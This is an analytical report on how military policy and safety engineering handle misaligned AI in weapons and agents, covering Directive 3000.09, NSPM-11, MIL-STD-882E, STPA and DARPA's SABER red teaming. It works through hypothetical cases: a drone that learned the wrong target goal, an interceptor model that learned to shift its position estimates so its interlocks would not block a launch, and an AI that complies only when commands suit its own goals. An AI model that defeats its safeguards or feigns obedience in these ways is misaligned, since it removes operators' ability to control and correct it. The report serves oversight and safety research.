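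A defense official speaking on background called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense's account. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters much the same, according to Breaking Defense, and attributed the timing to a rule that directives must be reissued, updated or canceled every ten years. The removal of "loss of control" therefore looks like an editing decision, and it is unlikely that anyone at the Pentagon had concluded that the military's own weapons would always stay under control.

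### Which weapons senior officials review

The directive requires an extra review for some weapons but does not ban any, although people inside and outside the department often think it does, as Lawfare points out. Before formal development of a weapon that needs this review begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that its design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and protects against failures. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.

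Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. At this stage the reviewers want evidence from tests and a system for monitoring the weapon in use, which must detect changes in its surroundings, its data inputs and how people use it. Monitoring might help with the radar-seeking drone, whose problems began when the battlefield stopped resembling the simulator, but it would help less with a system whose behavior was wrong from the start but went unnoticed.

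The drone would need this review because it chooses its own targets and is used to attack, but the Patriot probably would not. The department exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description when they fire automatically at missiles. The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles, but the kinds of weapon behind the best-documented automated shootdowns can go without the senior review as a result. The directive's rules on design and testing still apply to these weapons.

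A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This standard is hard to apply to a trained model, because engineers might retrain the drone on a few new types of enemy radar and consider the change minor, while the new training data teaches it a different goal. The directive requires testing after changes, but largely to confirm that "critical safety features" still work. A working group from the offices involved can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when a military department or another part of the Pentagon asks.

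Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the directive's full review process in its first decade, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. This is partly because the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, as Horowitz later told reporters, and the most advanced autonomous weapons were still at that stage. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the department has since refused to discuss the process for particular weapons. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer has ever asked what objective a weapon learned.

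The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow such a waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews.

### The power to disengage

The directive's strongest protection against a misaligned weapon comes from the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", requires that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", whatever the cause of that behavior. The directive applies this principle to all AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including weapons exempt from the senior review.

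Some of the more specific rules are weaker. The directive requires that operators have "clear procedures" for switching functions off, but even clear procedures fail if the system does not respond to them. It also does not require testers to check whether a weapon would ever work around a shutdown command, a test that would be reasonable for a capable AI agent, though not for a Patriot missile system.

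A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area must break off or request input. It can follow this rule only if its software detects that it has gone outside the limits and gives them priority over its target. The misaligned drone had accurate position data. Its designers should have programmed the boundary as a hard limit, separate from the trained model. The directive could reasonably be read as requiring something like that, but it leaves the method to the designers.

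The directive also covers only weapons, and excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. An AI agent that plans an air campaign, ranks targets for an analyst or manages supplies therefore falls outside it, unless the department treats the agent as part of a weapon system. The general AI principles still apply to such an agent, but it is not subject to the senior reviews and has fewer specific testing rules to meet.

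### "Imperfect alignment"

These agents are a large part of the strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set up seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another would give AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.

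In a paragraph titled "Speed Wins", the strategy tells the department to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." Readers familiar with AI research will probably take "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the objectives people intended. On that reading, the head of the American military has acknowledged that misaligned AI is a risk and decided in advance to tolerate some of that risk.

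The sentence may instead be about agreement among offices, which officials also call "alignment." The memorandum never defines the word. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" before making nearly the same comparison, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In that context, imperfect alignment could mean going ahead before every committee has agreed. The rest of the memorandum's paragraph fits this reading somewhat better, since it is about learning speed, adoption rates and how quickly projects deploy. If this reading is right, the strategy does not discuss misaligned AI at all.

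The strategy affects the checks that might find a misaligned system. It lists testing and certification among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive most of its requirements. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review, because the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. The under secretary for research and engineering, who must set up the board, is also one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development.

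The strategy also sets a target of having the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That may be sensible for an office assistant, but it leaves little time to check an agent involved in targeting for behavior that earlier versions did not have. The AI opponents the strategy mentions are other countries' systems. A simulation project called Ender's Foundry is supposed to keep the United States "ahead of AI-enabled adversaries", and another project will experiment with ways of fighting with and against AI.

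The strategy kept the department's earlier guidance on responsible AI, on which Directive 3000.09 relies for much of what it requires of AI, but redirected it. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the strategy "clarified" that responsible AI means using models free from vendors' limits on lawful military use. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and the examples GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

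NPR also reported that, in the same review, GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. These limits matter less for the staffing figures. The division that helps the rest of the department apply the guidance was authorized to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the positions by February 2026.

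### Controllability and steerability in NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and put the right emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability.

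The definitions come close to distinguishing misalignment from loss of control. Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". If a system learned the wrong objective, its developers failed to steer it. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to "take corrective action as needed". The radar-seeking drone's developers did not steer it successfully, but it would remain controllable if its operator noticed the detour and could call it back. The memorandum asks agencies to prioritize research on both properties.

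The definition of an incident does not use this vocabulary. "AI incident response" covers preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from lost or leaked data and from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", including "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". The word "including" leaves room for other causes, but a misaligned system may not show any degradation. The drone flew well, navigated accurately and found a powerful radar, so it would have scored well on most measures of performance. An incident team that waited for performance to drop would not have been alerted.

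NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response" may matter little in practice, because the document never uses the term again and its public text makes no one responsible for that work. The White House also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign the responsibility. Within 120 days, agencies had to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing AI. Either could fill the gap if its drafters used the definitions of steerability and controllability.

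The memorandum names companies and adversaries as the actors to guard against. Agencies must ensure that neither can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. This requirement followed a dispute, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in which the AI developer Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against certain military uses. The concern is reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off a model might leave soldiers without it in battle. But the requirement also removes one way of stopping a system that has gone wrong, unless the government keeps an equally effective switch of its own.

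### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due on September 3, 2026. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An autonomous weapon that disregarded its commander's limits would fail that requirement. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, and much of it concerns contractors, so the phrase could also be aimed at companies that try to restrict how the military uses their products.

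The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. The directive was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). On November 30, the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which they want to begin operating by October 2027, sent the department a list of deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadlines cover guidance to the forces, robotics careers and the nomination of a commander, but not a revised weapons directive. This is only weak evidence that no revision exists, and the department could have completed one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

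The order to hurry worried some in Congress. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks to American and allied forces if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews would suit a technology that changes this fast, and would give officials a regular chance to add misalignment to the list of causes.

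They could also change which systems the directive covers. CSIS proposes treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. That could bring some AI agents under the testing and disengagement rules that now apply to armed drones. CSIS's argument is about how future wars will be fought, not about misaligned software. But scope may matter more here than the wording of "failure", because a better definition of failure would have no effect on an agent the directive doesn't cover.

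### What Congress has asked for

Congress has kept the same division between enemies and the department's own equipment. Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, set up a steering committee to prepare the department for AI more advanced than today's. The section uses "threat landscape" for what adversaries might do with such AI, and covers the department's own advanced AI under adoption, risk and oversight. The same committee handles both subjects, so its members could decide that a sufficiently capable friendly system belongs in the threat analysis too, though the section's wording does not suggest this.

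The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would turn some of Directive 3000.09 into law. It would require human judgment over the use of force without specifying what that judgment involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Defense Department would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. Putting these rules in a statute would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, since it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

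The 2027 legislation also proposes a repository of AI incidents. Planners lack a record of how often friendly AI systems pursue the wrong objective, and the repository could begin to supply one. It would be much more useful if investigators recorded the cause of each incident and included near misses. If they entered the radar-seeking drone as a navigation malfunction, for example, misalignment would look rarer than it is.

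Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment on AI systems that resist shutdown. It is much closer to this report's subject than the rest of the bill, because it describes a danger that comes from the system itself rather than from an intruder or a broken part. It is also narrow, since the drone would not resist being switched off, and a misaligned system can do a good deal of damage before anyone tries to switch it off. Neither the repository nor the amendment binds the department unless it is in the final act.

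### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rulebook on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), governs how the Ministry of Defence develops and uses AI. It requires senior officers in the ministry's main organizations to take responsibility for AI, and it puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The 2022 policy also ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Dependability is a standard for equipment, and a British project team would most naturally treat a wrongly learned goal as a problem of reliability or harm. That could still lead to thorough testing, but it would not by itself lead the team to ask whether the system might adapt to its safeguards.

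NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in October 2021. Under the governability principle, which closely follows the American one, members should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance's strategy deals separately with states and other actors that might try to manipulate or sabotage its AI. Members thus agreed that they should be able to switch off a misbehaving system whatever the cause, but they described only outsiders as threats. The principles are general, and each member has to work out its own tests and procedures.

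China's diplomats have described an uncontrollable weapon more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five features that together make an autonomous weapon unacceptable: lethality, a complete lack of human control, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and learning from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Because a weapon must have all five, one that people could switch off would remain acceptable whatever it had learned. In July 2025, a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, also warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for designs that can halt excessive force in time. Diplomatic papers and newspaper commentary are weak evidence of how the Chinese military tests its weapons or plans to stop them.

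## How safety engineers rate the failures of their own systems

Directive 3000.09 leaves most of the detail on weapon safety to a military standard. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets out how engineers should find the hazards in anything the department buys and decide which ones it can accept. No other public process makes the American military consider harm from its own equipment so systematically. A misaligned weapon falls within the standard's scope because it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, whatever the cause.

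The latest version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It added harm to civilians to what engineers must consider, as two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), explained in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. It did not add rules for AI. Green told a defense conference in 2023 that the standard had no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. A year later, DeLuca reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and planned a successor, 882F, if the department approved one. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated May 1, still cites 882E.

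### From a hazard to a signature

Engineers start by looking for hazards in the system's hardware, its software, its users and the places where it will operate, and by studying accidents with similar systems. They rate each hazard, reduce the risk, check that the reduction worked and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. They record all of this in a tracking file for as long as the system is in service.

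The rating combines severity and probability, much as the Army's risk worksheet does for an operation. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could, for example, leave someone with a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. Programs can define the probability levels in numbers. The ranges below come from an example in the standard's appendix.

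| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

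The catastrophic column has no "Low" rating, so someone has to accept at least a medium risk unless engineers eliminate a lethal hazard. Training and protective equipment do not count as eliminating it.

A risk's rating determines who can accept it. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the program manager can accept medium and low risks. The program executive officer, who typically oversees several programs, can accept serious risks. Only the acquisition chief of the military department or of the whole Department of Defense can accept high risks. A representative of the people who will use the system must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

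### How much control the software has

Engineers have records of how often parts wear out, but according to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers therefore rate how much control the software has over dangerous hardware and how severe the worst mishap could be. They combine the two ratings into a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

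| Control category | What the software does | Index if the mishap is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no planned way for anyone to step in safely | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows a warning on which the operator must act at once | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
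| Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

Autonomous functions get the most scrutiny because nothing downstream will catch their errors. At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. If a mishap would be critical instead of catastrophic, semi-autonomous software moves from index 1 to index 2, but autonomous software stays at index 1.

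The code analysis is the weak part when the system is a trained model. The Patriot's programmers wrote classification criteria that another engineer could read and criticize, whereas a neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, and those numbers contain what the network learned. The department has separate guidance on rigor for machine learning, which DeLuca and Vega listed among the foundations of an online course on AI system safety. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work at the Army command responsible for aviation and missiles to adapt risk assessment to such software.

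Under the standard, a program that has not completed the index 1 tasks must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the program manager must either fund the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. This rule would suit a model that nobody yet knows how to analyze, but a team that had read the network's code and run the required tests could honestly report that the tasks were complete.

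### Rating an autonomous interceptor

In an imaginary example, a battery of interceptor missiles guards an air base. A trained model sorts radar tracks into aircraft and missiles, and in automatic mode the battery fires at anything the model labels a missile unless an operator stops it within a few seconds. The engineers record one hazard, which is that the model labels a friendly jet as a missile in automatic mode. The mishap would be the loss of the jet and its crew, so they rate the severity as catastrophic.

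The software is semi-autonomous if those few seconds are enough for an operator to intervene, and autonomous otherwise. The engineers might disagree about which category applies, but the index is 1 in both cases.

Next, the engineers need a probability. Suppose that in tests the model mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000, and that 5,000 friendly flights pass the battery each year. If the engineers count per flight, the probability is 1 in 10,000, which is rated remote, and the risk is serious. If they count per year of operation, the rate is about one firing at a friendly jet every two years, which is rated frequent, and the risk is high. The standard allows either method if the program documents its definitions. A year is the more sensible unit because the base will be exposed for years, so the engineers record a high risk.

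The engineers then look for ways to reduce the risk, in the standard's order of effectiveness. The best option would be to design the hazard out, for instance by removing automatic mode, but the battery would then be too slow to stop ballistic missiles. Retraining the model on more examples of descending jets helps only a little. So they add two engineered safeguards called interlocks. One blocks a launch if the target answers an identification query, and the other blocks it if the target is inside a corridor reserved for returning aircraft. Warnings rank lower, and procedures and training rank last. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could kill. The Air Force's 2003 order that Patriots must not fire without its approval was a procedural safeguard, although it did stop the shootdowns.

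In tests, each interlock fails once in every 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million uses. The model mislabels a jet once every two years, so the battery should shoot one down about once in two million years of operation. That rate counts as improbable, which lowers the risk to medium. The team doesn't count on the operator to prevent a shootdown. It verifies the interlocks and records the result, and the program manager signs off.

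### Two safeguards with one cause

The manager's signature depends on the two interlocks failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each interlock's failures come from a cause that disables both. In this battery, that cause could be an error in the radar track, which both interlocks use. If the track puts the jet in the wrong position, the identification query goes out in the wrong direction and the jet appears to be outside its corridor.

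Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with a simple formula. If *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails and *β* is the share of its failures with a common cause, then both fail with a probability of about

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* at 0.001 and *β* at 0.1, shared failures contribute 0.0001 and coincidental failures contribute 0.00000081. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if all failures were independent.

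The shared term also limits the benefit of improving or adding interlocks. If a tenth of each interlock's failures are still shared, making each one ten times more reliable cuts joint failures only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if they failed independently. A third interlock that used the same track would hardly help. Giving one of the existing interlocks its own radar would help more.

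An appendix to the standard offers another way to rate a software defect, by counting the "independent functioning interlocks" that remain between it and a catastrophe. The risk is high with none, serious with one, and medium with two. For the air-base battery, the count gives the same answer as the arithmetic because both assume that the interlocks are independent, and both are right only if that is true. Engineers can find a shared radar by tracing the wiring, but a shared dependence on something a model learned is much harder to detect.

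### A fault that responds to the safeguard

Common causes of failure are a familiar problem, and careful teams look for them. A misaligned model breaks the more basic assumption that a fault does not respond to the safeguard, because the model, unlike a cracked valve, can behave better while it is being inspected.

Suppose the battery's model also estimates each target's position, and its developers trained it in a simulator with the interlocks running. The simulator rewarded every launch at a track the model had labeled a missile. Real missiles sometimes passed through the corridor, where the interlock blocked the launch and the model got no reward. The model learned to shift its position estimate slightly so that the target appeared outside the corridor and the launch went ahead. This does not require the model to represent the interlock. In service, it does the same with a friendly jet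 it has mislabeled as a missile, and the shifted position also misdirects the identification query.

The engineers measured their failure rate of one in 1,000 for ordinary errors, which occur whether or not a launch is at stake. The rate does not cover errors that occur because the interlock would otherwise block a launch. In the worst case, such errors make both interlocks fail every time the model mislabels a jet.

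| How the interlocks fail | Chance that both fail | Friendly jets shot down | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million years | Medium | Program manager |
| A tenth of failures share a cause | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 years | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Whenever the model mislabels a jet | Certain | 1 in 2 years | High | Acquisition chief |

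The hardware is the same in all three rows. A better interlock of the same design might not help, because the developers might retrain the model with it in place, and the model could then learn a way around that one too.

Another weakness is that the severity scale's top category begins at one death, so losing one jet scores the same as losing a squadron. This matters little for most equipment, because separate aircraft rarely have the same accident on the same day. But if forty batteries ran the same model, one unfamiliar situation could trigger all of them. Under the standard, engineers consider the whole fleet when they estimate probability, but the expected number of mishaps is the same whether forty shootdowns happen over ten years or in one afternoon.

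Engineers could still list a wrongly learned goal as a hazard, but specialists have tended to look for other causes. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), written by an analyst of autonomy for the Joint Staff, named two causes that might lead a weapon to act against its own forces, a cyberattack on its algorithms and a takeover of its programming. For weapons that failed to follow orders, it named malfunction and jamming. The article predates the current generation of AI agents, and the Department of Defense's engineering office now calls it "imperative" to develop system safety further for AI and autonomy.

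### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to treat accidents as failures. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed an alternative called Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, someone or something has to keep a system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, even if every part works as designed.

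*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, applied the model to the Patriot's destruction of the British Tornado. McCarthy explains that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening and a "process model", its own picture of the thing it controls. Most accidents happen when that picture is wrong. The Patriot crew fits this description well, since they had almost no feedback to correct their belief that a missile was coming at them.

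McCarthy began with the aircraft, the battery and their crews and worked up through the levels of command, asking at each level why people had acted as they did and whether anyone had been responsible for enforcing each safety limit. McCarthy found control flaws in several areas, a conclusion closer to the British inquiry's than to the American inquiry's.

Leveson's criticism of probability estimates, as McCarthy reports it, also applies to the air-base battery. Such estimates treat the events that begin an accident as independent, but organizations drift toward greater risk, which makes several of those events more likely at once. The Army's growing trust in automatic mode after 1991, which John Hawley describes, was a drift of this sort. Such trust can weaken training, supervision and the demand for better software at the same time, and no test of a single component would detect this.

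STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, uses the same ideas to look for possible accidents before they happen. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe. The battery's operator, for example, might fail to abort a launch at a friendly jet, abort a launch at a real missile, abort too late, or hold fire for so long that a missile gets through. Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen.

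The method does not need a failure rate, which is an advantage with new software, but it does not produce one either, so a program using MIL-STD-882E would still have to fill in the matrix. Engineers can use the method alongside the standard, because the standard requires a systematic search for hazards without limiting them to one technique.

### A system that complies when it suits its goals

Researchers have already used STPA to describe a misaligned system that looks obedient. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI and includes a table of prompts for engineers. It covers only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and it applies the prompts to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

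One entry in their table concerns an AI system whose goals differ from those its designer intended and its controller assumes. The system obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. The unsafe control action occurs when the controller does not give a shutdown command, or gives one for the wrong length of time. The table lists the cause as a failure of the controller's process model.

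Treating the operators' false belief about the system as the cause is useful because the analyst then has to ask what feedback would correct the belief and whether the system can influence that feedback. In the air-base battery, an analyst who asks this will look at the position estimate that the model supplies to its own interlocks. An engineer who asked only how often each interlock fails could easily miss it.

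Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not try to address alignment, that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every path to loss of control, and that they did not compare STPA with other methods. They also leave out malicious people, collusion between AI agents in separate systems, and organizations above the immediate operator. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI much more capable than people.

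STPA can therefore represent a system that only appears compliant, which makes it more useful to planners than the probability matrix in that respect. It cannot show whether a particular system is only appearing to comply. That requires evidence from tests, which is hard to get because some models behave differently when tested. The analysis also describes a system at one moment, so if engineers add a safeguard and the system learns a way around it, someone has to redo the analysis. An analyst could list ways around the new safeguard in advance, but would have to think of them from the system's point of view, much as a red team plans from an enemy's.

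## Testing and red teams

Militaries already use red teams, which attack their own side's systems or plans, usually by playing the enemy, so that the military can fix weaknesses before a real enemy finds them. Ordinary testers check whether a system does what its users need. Both groups could miss a misaligned system if the testers see only good behavior and the red team looks only for ways an outsider could attack.

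### What operational testers check

The Department of Defense tests weapons at two stages. Developmental testers work alongside the engineers building a weapon. Operational testers later check whether troops can use it successfully under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the military services, oversees operational tests for programs on an oversight list.

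The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of systems that contain AI. Testers must withhold data from the developers, including examples unlike the training data. They measure how often the system does its tasks correctly and how often it "performed unintended tasks". They also check whether users can predict the system's actions and react to unexpected ones. If the system shows emergent behavior, meaning unexpected behavior that nobody explicitly programmed, testers must describe it. The manual deals separately with enemy attacks on the AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to deceive it.

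These checks would give testers several chances to notice a wrongly learned goal. However, the manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", because the procedures for testing them are not yet mature. It therefore excludes the radar-seeking drone, which learned its goal through reinforcement learning, and agents built on language models. The department's general test rules and Directive 3000.09 still apply to the drone, but its testers would lack the most detailed instructions.

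The Department of Defense has two guidebooks for developmental testers, and both leave out some kinds of AI. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter what a model does. It leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI-controlled drones because they act physically. It excludes business software and decision aids that don't act physically, which probably rules out an AI agent that plans an air campaign.

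The autonomy guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces probe a system for weaknesses. It lists this method as a remedy for exploitable vulnerabilities, but not for safety or ethics problems. The ethics problems include "ungovernable systems", which people cannot switch off after unintended behavior. A tester who followed these lists would use a simulated enemy to look for ways of attacking the system, and other methods, such as the hazard analysis STPA, to find out whether it might resist being switched off. The guidebook also recommends that red teams keep working on systems already in service, and "exploit vulnerabilities or induce failures". A team could induce a failure without playing an enemy, for instance by moving a friendly radar.

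### Whom the cyber red teams play

The Department of Defense's most formal rules for red teams concern hacking. The National Security Agency certifies each cyber red team, and U.S. Cyber Command authorizes it to operate across the department's networks. Under the department's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), a team's task is to "emulate a potential adversary's exploitations or attack capabilities" and to demonstrate the effect on operations.

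| Role | What the team attacks | Who knows about the attack | Whom the team plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition tester | A system that the department is buying | Often the system's owners, who may work openly with the team | An attacker with realistic capabilities |
| Operational vulnerability assessor | A live network | Only a few trusted agents | An adversary |
| Aggressor | Networks used in an exercise | The staff controlling the exercise | A particular cyber threat actor, whose methods the team copies where it can |

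Red teams assume an opponent other than the system under test. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives them profiles of hostile hackers, based on intelligence about how those hackers operate. A team that wanted to play the part of one of the Defense Department's own AI agents would have no such profile, and would probably have to build one with the model's developers.

The instruction uses broader language in one place, where it lets teams look for weaknesses that "internal or external actors" may exploit. An internal actor is normally a person with authorized access, but an AI agent with its own network account would also fit the description. A team playing a human insider would start from much the same position as a misaligned agent. The rest of the instruction does not develop the idea. Its reporting rules, for example, call for findings on how "an adversary could exploit" a weakness.

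### SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, is trying to build a red team specifically for battlefield AI through a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of such systems in operation "remain largely unknown" because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under controlled conditions.

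DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), defines an AI red team as experts who "emulate a potential adversary". DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one exercise the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The team can place deceptive objects in the surroundings, interfere with sensors, hack the data pipeline or craft inputs that fool the model. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline for judging the new ones.

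The red team in DARPA's SABER program starts with no passwords, no copy of the model and no pre-installed hidden access. DARPA wanted these limits because earlier studies often gave attackers full access to a model and complete control of its inputs, which a battlefield enemy would rarely have. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will receive varying amounts of information about its target so that DARPA can compare the effects of different levels of access. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, told DARPA that the underexplored problem was how an adversary could combine several kinds of attack to cause real harm.

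A misaligned system would already be inside the vehicle, receiving the sensor data and sending the steering commands. Starting outside is a sensible way for the red team to simulate an enemy, but the team could become very good at breaking in without learning what the vehicle's own software might do unprompted. SABER also concentrates on discriminative models, which interpret data, for instance by recognizing objects. It leaves out generative models, and therefore most AI agents.

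Some of its tools might still help against misalignment. One attack DARPA suggests is tampering with training data so that a model does worse in a particular environment "while still performing well on test ranges". A wrongly learned goal can produce the same pattern without tampering, so a method that exposes a poisoned model might also expose a misaligned one.

### Good results from the wrong goal

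Suppose the radar-seeking drone makes 300 test flights over a range where the strongest radar is always inside the assigned area, and it completes every flight correctly. Under a standard statistical rule, testers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. But the rule holds only for flights like those in the test. If an allied radar outside the area is the strongest signal on one real mission in five, the drone's failure rate will be 20 percent.

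More varied tests would probably have caught this. If each test flight had had a 1 percent chance of putting the strongest radar outside the area, 300 flights would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. Testers can also create such cases deliberately. The operational test manual mentions combinatorial testing, which systematically varies conditions together. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million possible combinations, but eight well-chosen flights can cover every combination of any two conditions. If those conditions included whether a radar was inside the area and whether its signal was the strongest, at least one flight would put the strongest radar outside the area, and testers would see the drone fly toward it.

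For a system this simple, a careful test planner may achieve as much as a red team, but someone has to think to put the radar on the list, and the simulator's designers did not.

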